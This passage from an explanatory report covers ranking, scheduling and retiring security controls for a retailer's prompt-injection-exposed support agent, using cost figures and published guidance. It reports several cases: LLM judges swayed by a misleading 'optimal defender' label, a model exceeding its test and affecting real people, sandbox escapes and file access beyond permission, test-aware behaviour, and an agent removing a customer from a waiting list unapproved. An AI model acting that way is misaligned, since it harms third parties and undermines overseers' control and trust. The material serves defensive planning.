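| $62,000 | Access restriction, refund limit, log review | $185,000 | $123,000 |
| $102,000 | Access restriction, refund limit, masking | $199,000 | $97,000 |

The $102,000 set replaces log review in the $62,000 set with masking, so no single ranked list could produce both. If management has already set aside $102,000 for security and wants the lowest possible risk, the retailer should buy masking. If it can spend the money elsewhere, it should stop at $42,000, where the net benefit is highest.

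The calculation probably undervalues log review. Once access is restricted, log review costs $20,000 and saves only $10,000 in leak losses, but it might also catch wrongful refunds and would help the retailer notice if the access rule stopped working. The retailer could add the refund savings to its estimate, or review the log weekly to reduce the cost.

An agent with more tools needs a more detailed calculation, because an attacker may have several routes to the same data. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) use attack graphs, which map the steps an attacker could take and the controls that apply to each. They assume that the effects of controls on the same route multiply, and they measure risk as the attacker's chance of success along the best remaining route. Suppose the retailer's agent could leak addresses in a reply or in the note attached to a refund. A filter that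 stopped 90% of leaks in replies would achieve little if the attacker could use the refund note instead.

Malacaria and Zhang compared the best set of controls for each graph with the results of two simple rules: choosing the most effective controls first, regardless of the routes, and choosing the controls that cover the most steps, regardless of how well they work. Neither rule gave consistently good results. The number of possible sets doubles with every extra control, but specialised software can usually solve graphs with 20,000 points in less than four minutes.

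Choosing the best set depends on accurate estimates, which Malacaria and Zhang acknowledge organisations often cannot obtain. The retailer should therefore repeat the calculation with higher and lower leak probabilities. Access restriction and the refund limit together still have the highest net benefit at any probability from about 3% to 20%. Access restriction costs more than it saves below about 2.5%, and log review becomes worth adding above 20%.

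### Reasons to apply masking anyway

The retailer may still have good reasons to spend $60,000 on masking, including the law. GovTech Singapore advises organisations to consider the rules that apply to them, such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. If the retailer had a legal duty to keep certain data from the company that hosts its model, access restriction would not be enough, because the model would still read the ticket author's own record. The retailer should then look for the cheapest set of controls that meets this duty. Leaving the data out of the agent's queries might be enough.

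Masking also has benefits that the leak calculation omits. As the second control, it costs $36,000 a year more than it saves, so it would break even if keeping personal data from the model's provider were worth $36,000 a year. Counting harm to customers would narrow the gap but not close it. If each leak cost customers another $1,000,000, masking would save $36,000 a year instead of $24,000.

Another possible reason is defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails. The retailer must avoid counting this benefit twice, because its 80% estimate for access restriction already allows for configuration errors. A stronger argument is that a ruinous leak of the whole customer table is worth paying extra to avoid, provided that masking would still work when the access rule failed.

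The retailer could also adopt only part of the control. Suppose it could hide card numbers and dates of birth for $8,000 a year, without a detector for free text. If this prevented 30% of the leak losses that remained after access restriction, it would save $12,000 and have a ROSI of 50%.

### Asking a language model to rank the controls

Malacaria and Zhang tested how well language models choose which controls to buy, and how well they judge such choices. They built seven attack graphs from real types of attack, such as ransomware and the theft of payment card data, and set three or four budgets for each, which gave 27 cases. For every case they collected eight sets of controls. Four came from language models, one from an optimisation program and two from the simple rules. The last was a deliberately poor set that used at least 80% of the budget.

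Four models then judged all the sets without knowing where each came from. They gave each set a label from "very bad" to "excellent", which Malacaria and Zhang converted to a score from 1 to 6. The optimal sets averaged 4.82, those chosen by language models 4.29 to 4.63, and the poor ones 1.76. The models could therefore usually recognise a bad plan when they had neutral names and a clear map of the attack.

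When Malacaria and Zhang called the poor set "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44. In 26% of cases it scored higher than the truly optimal set had under a neutral name. That share rose to 71% when the instructions asked for numerical scores and no longer mentioned risk reduction. A vendor that calls its own product "best practice" in a proposal could influence a model in the same way.

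The judgements also became less reliable on larger problems. The rank correlation between the models' ratings and the calculated risk had a magnitude of 0.87 on the smallest graph, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.27 on the largest. Of the sets chosen by language models, Claude's came closest to the optimum but received the lowest average rating of the four. In one case with numerical scores, the judges preferred a set built around a well-known form of encryption, even though it did not cover the attack routes in the graph very well.

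The models' ratings depended heavily on the graph. When Malacaria and Zhang replaced the controls' names with numbers but kept the graph, the ratings changed little. When they removed the graph too, the rule that picks the most effective controls received the highest average rating, 5.42, compared with 4.31 for the optimal sets. A manager who gives a model only a list of controls and their efficacy may get much the same answer as they would by sorting the list by efficacy.

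The study gave the models only high, medium and low ratings for each control but gave the optimisation program numbers, which may explain some of the disagreement. Newer models may do better, and the study did not test whether a misleading label would sway human experts. Malacaria and Zhang recommend neutral names, a clear map of the attack routes, several models as judges and a check against a formal calculation.

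Models did better when Malacaria and Zhang asked them to write a program for choosing the controls. All four models' programs found the lowest possible risk whenever they finished, although two sometimes ran out of time on larger graphs. The retailer has only 32 sets to compare, so it could ask a model to write the calculation, then supply its own estimates and check a few results by hand.

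## Which controls to apply now and which to build over time

By the retailer's estimates, access restriction and the refund limit are the best investments, and its engineers can have both running within a month. Other useful controls take most of a year to build. The agent will be answering tickets in the meantime, so the retailer needs to schedule the controls as well as rank them.

### Immediate and long-term controls

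An immediate control starts working within days or weeks, needs little else in place first and is easy to undo. A long-term control takes months, depends on other work or uses money that the organisation can't recover. Importance doesn't determine which kind a control is. For example, access restriction prevents more loss than any other control on the retailer's list, and it is also one of the quickest to install.

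| Control | Time to effect | What has to exist first | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | One day | Nothing | Change a setting |
| Access restriction | Two weeks | A verified customer number for each ticket | Change the database rule |
| Daily log review | Two weeks | A log of tool calls | Stop the reviews |
| Ready-made ticket classifier | One to two months | Test tickets, and staff to check what it flags | Switch it off |
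| Redesign that keeps ticket text from influencing the choice of tools | Nine months | A fixed list of the jobs the agent may do | Go back to the old agent and write off the money |

Many controls have one version that is quick to set up and another that takes longer. For example, the retailer's security analyst could soon start reading a plain file of tool calls, while automatic alerts might take months to set up.

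Easy reversal matters because early estimates are rough. If the access rule sends clerks 100 tickets a day instead of the expected ten, an engineer can loosen it that afternoon. But if the retailer discovers the same problem in the eighth month of a redesign, it will have already spent most of the budget.

When one engineer has to install several controls, the best order comes from dividing each control's daily net benefit by the days of work it needs and starting with the highest result. The refund limit is worth about $50 per working day and takes one day to install. Access restriction is worth about $460 per working day and takes ten. Installing the refund limit first delays access restriction by one day, which costs $460. The opposite order delays the refund limit by ten days, which costs $500. The refund limit therefore goes first by a narrow margin, even though its yearly benefit is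 only about a ninth as large. A job that other controls depend on, such as giving the agent its own account, should move further up the order.

### The cost of waiting for a redesign

Suppose the retailer wants to rebuild its agent so that untrusted ticket text can't influence which tools the agent uses, as in CaMeL. The redesign takes nine months, costs $250,000 and cuts the remaining losses by 90%.

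The old agent keeps running while the engineers build the new one. Without controls, its expected losses are $230,000 a year. Access restriction lowers them to $70,000.

| Over nine months | No controls | Access restriction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $172,500 | $52,500 |
| Cost of the control | $0 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **$172,500** | **$82,500** |

Access restriction therefore saves $90,000 during the wait, or $10,000 a month. The retailer would lose little by taking engineers away from the lasting solution to work on this temporary measure. If two weeks of work on the access rule delayed the redesign by two weeks, the retailer would lose about $2,400 of the redesign's savings.

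Once the redesign is running, it saves 90% of the remaining $70,000, or $63,000 a year. Before discounting and upkeep, it pays back its $250,000 cost in just under four years. A discount rate of 8% extends payback to about five years. Adding $20,000 a year of upkeep extends it to just over eight, and the retailer may well have replaced the agent by then.

The 90% figure is also too high for refunds, because keeping untrusted text from influencing the choice of tools does little to stop an agent from misreading the returns policy. If the redesign reduced only leak losses, it would save $36,000 a year and take almost seven years to pay back, even before upkeep.

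The retailer can restrict access in two weeks, so the fair way to value the redesign is by the losses it would prevent after that. A team that wants approval for the redesign might instead present its savings without access restriction, which would be $207,000 a year, enough to pay for the redesign in about 14 months.

On these numbers, the retailer should install the two cheap controls and postpone the redesign. It can also decide now when to go ahead with the redesign. If it wants payback within two years, the redesign becomes worthwhile when the remaining losses exceed about $139,000 a year, which could happen if the agent gained more powerful tools.

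### What published guidance puts first

OpenAI ends its enterprise guide with a checklist of first actions for security chiefs. It starts with an inventory of all agents that records each one's owner, purpose, access and possible actions. Next, the security chief ranks the agents by how much harm each could do and sets conditions for giving any of them more reach. The later steps cover limits on access, realistic tests, reviews after changes and plans for intervention.

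On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced more cautious joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider solutions that don't involve an agent. An appendix lists what an organisation should have before it introduces any agent, including minimal permissions, credentials that expire when a job ends and a tested plan for responding to incidents.

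IMDA also begins by asking whether a task suits an agent, since fixed software may serve some tasks better. The organisation deploying the agent then limits the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan. Human accountability, technical controls and user training follow, although IMDA treats these as areas to revisit repeatedly.

| Publisher | Where to start | How to expand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | List the agents and rank them by possible harm | Document likely failures and abuses, and decide which actions need approval |
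| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Choose low-risk tasks and meet the basic security requirements | Add access and autonomy in phases, with a way to roll them back |
| IMDA | Choose a suitable task and limit the agent | Roll out gradually, monitor, and review significant changes |

All three advise organisations to understand what an agent could do, restrict its access early and expand its role gradually, but they would treat the retailer's agent differently. The joint guidance, read literally, rules it out because it handles personal data and pays out money. OpenAI would allow it with an independent check before it sends money or contacts customers. IMDA leaves the retailer to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable.

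None of the publishers gives evidence for its sequence of controls. OpenAI doesn't compare companies that followed its sequence with companies that used another. The joint guidance relies on invented scenarios and warns that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. IMDA's case studies describe what companies did but don't measure incidents before and after. All three publishers also draw on threat lists from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would be.

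Some controls depend on others, which partly determines the order. A company can't restrict an agent its security team doesn't know about, so an inventory has to come early. The experiments with permission systems also support limiting access early. No comparable evidence shows, for example, whether an organisation should build its approval process before its monitoring, so the retailer should use its own estimates to decide.

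### Deployments that hold tasks back

Dayos decided which internal IT tickets to withhold from its agent before the agent went live. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets alone and 30% with an engineer's approval. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases to live systems.

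Dayos plans to reconsider some of that 10% once it has validated better safeguards in real use, such as anomaly detection while the agent is running. It already gets much of the benefit. Replacing the old ticketing system took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case shows that a company can divide work this way, but not how much doing so reduces risk, because IMDA reports no incident rates.

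Reversibility is a sensible test but easy to apply too narrowly. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if an agent gives the new password to an impostor, resetting it again doesn't undo what the impostor has read. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

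The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy. Agents with little autonomy get a quick review, while more autonomous ones go through an impact assessment or a review of their technical design. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels, so it is adding software at the gateway its AI traffic passes through to enforce written policies while agents run. It won't enable higher autonomy until that software is in place.

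This approach gives teams that want more autonomous agents a reason to support the security work. Requiring only that the policy layer exists is a weak condition, because a running layer can still contain bad policies. Dayos's condition is better in this respect because it requires validation in real environments, although IMDA's account gives no pass mark or date. The retailer could be more precise and let the agent issue refunds above $500 by itself once 600 test attacks in a row have failed and a month of past refunds has shown no serious errors.

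In October 2025, GovTech gave coding agents only to its own staff, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tool servers. During that phase, it built central logging and a way to connect to approved servers from an isolated environment, then had testers attack the new safeguards. Early users also exposed practical problems, such as too many approval requests, before they could affect thousands of others. The next phase extends the agents to other agencies and later to contractors.

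### Narrowing or postponing the service

Sometimes the best immediate step is to give the agent less to do. The joint guidance suggests reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may carry less risk than automating them with an agent. At the retailer, a tracking page could handle every ticket from a customer who only wants to know where a parcel is.

That would save money, but it would hardly change the risk of a leak, because an attacker could still write to the agent and the agent could still access the same records. To reduce the risk, the retailer has to narrow what the agent can access or do.

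The Frontier Model Forum describes a strict version for higher-risk uses while defences against prompt injection mature, in which no agent may combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate externally. The Supabase attack relied on all three, and the retailer's agent has all three. The retailer could remove the agent's access to private data and limit it to general questions, or have it draft replies for clerks to send.

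If the agent saves clerks ten minutes on each of 2,000 tickets a day, it saves the retailer about $4.9 million a year, before the agent's running costs. Waiting nine months for the redesign would give up more than $3.6 million to avoid the $82,500 cost of running with access restriction, so postponing the whole service makes no sense on these figures.

An agent that handled only 20 tickets a day would save about $49,000 a year. If it could reach the same 500,000 records, with the same chance of a leak, access restriction would still leave $40,000 of expected leak losses and cost at least $16,000 a year to set up and maintain. The retailer would do better to postpone that agent or give it access to far fewer records.

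The retailer could also postpone letting the agent handle refunds. If clerks handled all 100 daily refunds at two minutes each, their time would cost about $49,000 a year, more than the $30,000 of wrongful refunds this could prevent. The $2,000 refund limit is therefore a better choice. All these comparisons use average losses, but a risk of bankruptcy or serious harm to customers can still justify postponing a task.

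### How temporary controls become permanent

An interim control can easily stay in place too long because nothing forces anyone to replace it. Even with no controls, the retailer would have a 92% chance of going nine months without a leak. After a year without one, managers may conclude that the temporary arrangement works and spend the money for its replacement elsewhere.

That can be the right decision. Access restriction is worth keeping for as long as the agent runs in its present form. But a control can become less effective while it stays in place. Suppose engineers add an exception for gift orders, then one for a sales report, and never remove either. If efficacy falls from 80% to 50%, expected leak losses rise from $40,000 to $100,000 a year, while the control costs the same as before. The redesign would then save $117,000 a year and pay for itself in just over two years, but the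 organisation would only find this out by redoing the calculation.

The joint guidance includes an invented scenario with a similar failure. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid friction and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

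Employees at Stability Solutions vet messages from outsiders before they reach the company's public-facing agent. The company expects this control to become unnecessary as the agent improves, but IMDA mentions no date or test for deciding when. If the company has neither, staff could still be vetting messages years later, or could stop during a busy week because the agent seems fine.

Each temporary arrangement therefore needs a named owner and an expiry date. What happens on that date matters too. If a protection simply switches off, a forgotten deadline leaves the agent exposed. It is safer to put the expiry date on what the agent may do, so that a forgotten deadline reduces its powers. The retailer's list might look like this:

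| Temporary permission | Owner | Expires after | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issues refunds up to $500 without a clerk | Head of customer support | Three months | Clerks approve every refund |
| The agent can open gift orders that a clerk has approved | Database engineer | One month | Clerks answer questions about gifts |
| The agent sends replies while the analyst checks its log by hand | Security analyst | Six months | The agent only drafts replies |

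The owner should get a reminder a few weeks before the cut-off, because a sudden one could overwhelm the clerks, particularly if the agent could no longer send replies. Renewal should also require the owner to review the evidence again, since an owner who can renew with one click will probably do so every time.

The retailer should also review interim controls when their replacement arrives. If the redesign cut leak losses by 90%, access restriction would save only another $16,000 a year and still cost $40,000. The restriction would be worth keeping only if the redesign prevented less than 75% of leaks. Since the retailer won't know on the first day how many leaks the redesign prevents, it should keep the restriction until it has tested the new agent without it, using invented customers.

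### When to rank the controls again

Yearly reviews are too infrequent for agents, which can gain new tools within hours. OpenAI recommends reassessing an agent when it gets new tools, data, autonomy or a new environment to run in. IMDA adds changes in the law or the business and signs of worse performance to this list. It also suggests matching the review to the change, so a small edit to the agent's instructions needs only a light check, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full review.

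The retailer would have reason to redo the ranking if it gave the agent a tool that changes delivery addresses, because a hijacked agent could then redirect parcels. The same applies if it added customers' payment histories to the records the agent can read, but not if it only corrected a typo in the agent's greeting.

An incident should trigger a review even if it happened at another organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was then standard in such tests but no longer is. Any company that tests agents with an open internet connection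 has reason to rank network limits higher.

A new model can change the ranking of controls even if the agent's tools stay the same. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on an older model and expects sandbox escapes to cost it $100,000 a year. A $40,000 control that halved the loss would save $50,000. If the company upgraded to a newer model that escaped a tenth as often, the expected loss would fall to $10,000 and the same control would save only $5,000, so it would no longer be worth buying.

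However, the company shouldn't remove existing protection just because a newer model did better in tests, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a set of audits by Anthropic, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts contained evidence that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.2 could therefore try to escape more often in ordinary use than the tests suggest. Sandboxes can also have flaws, and Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit one to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

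A new model can also change the cost of a control. The retailer estimated that a defence using an extra 7,000 tokens per ticket would cost about $10,000 a year at $2 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. If the retailer moved its agent to Fable 5.2 and the extra tokens were all input, the same defence would cost about $41,000 a year, slightly more than the cost of access restriction.
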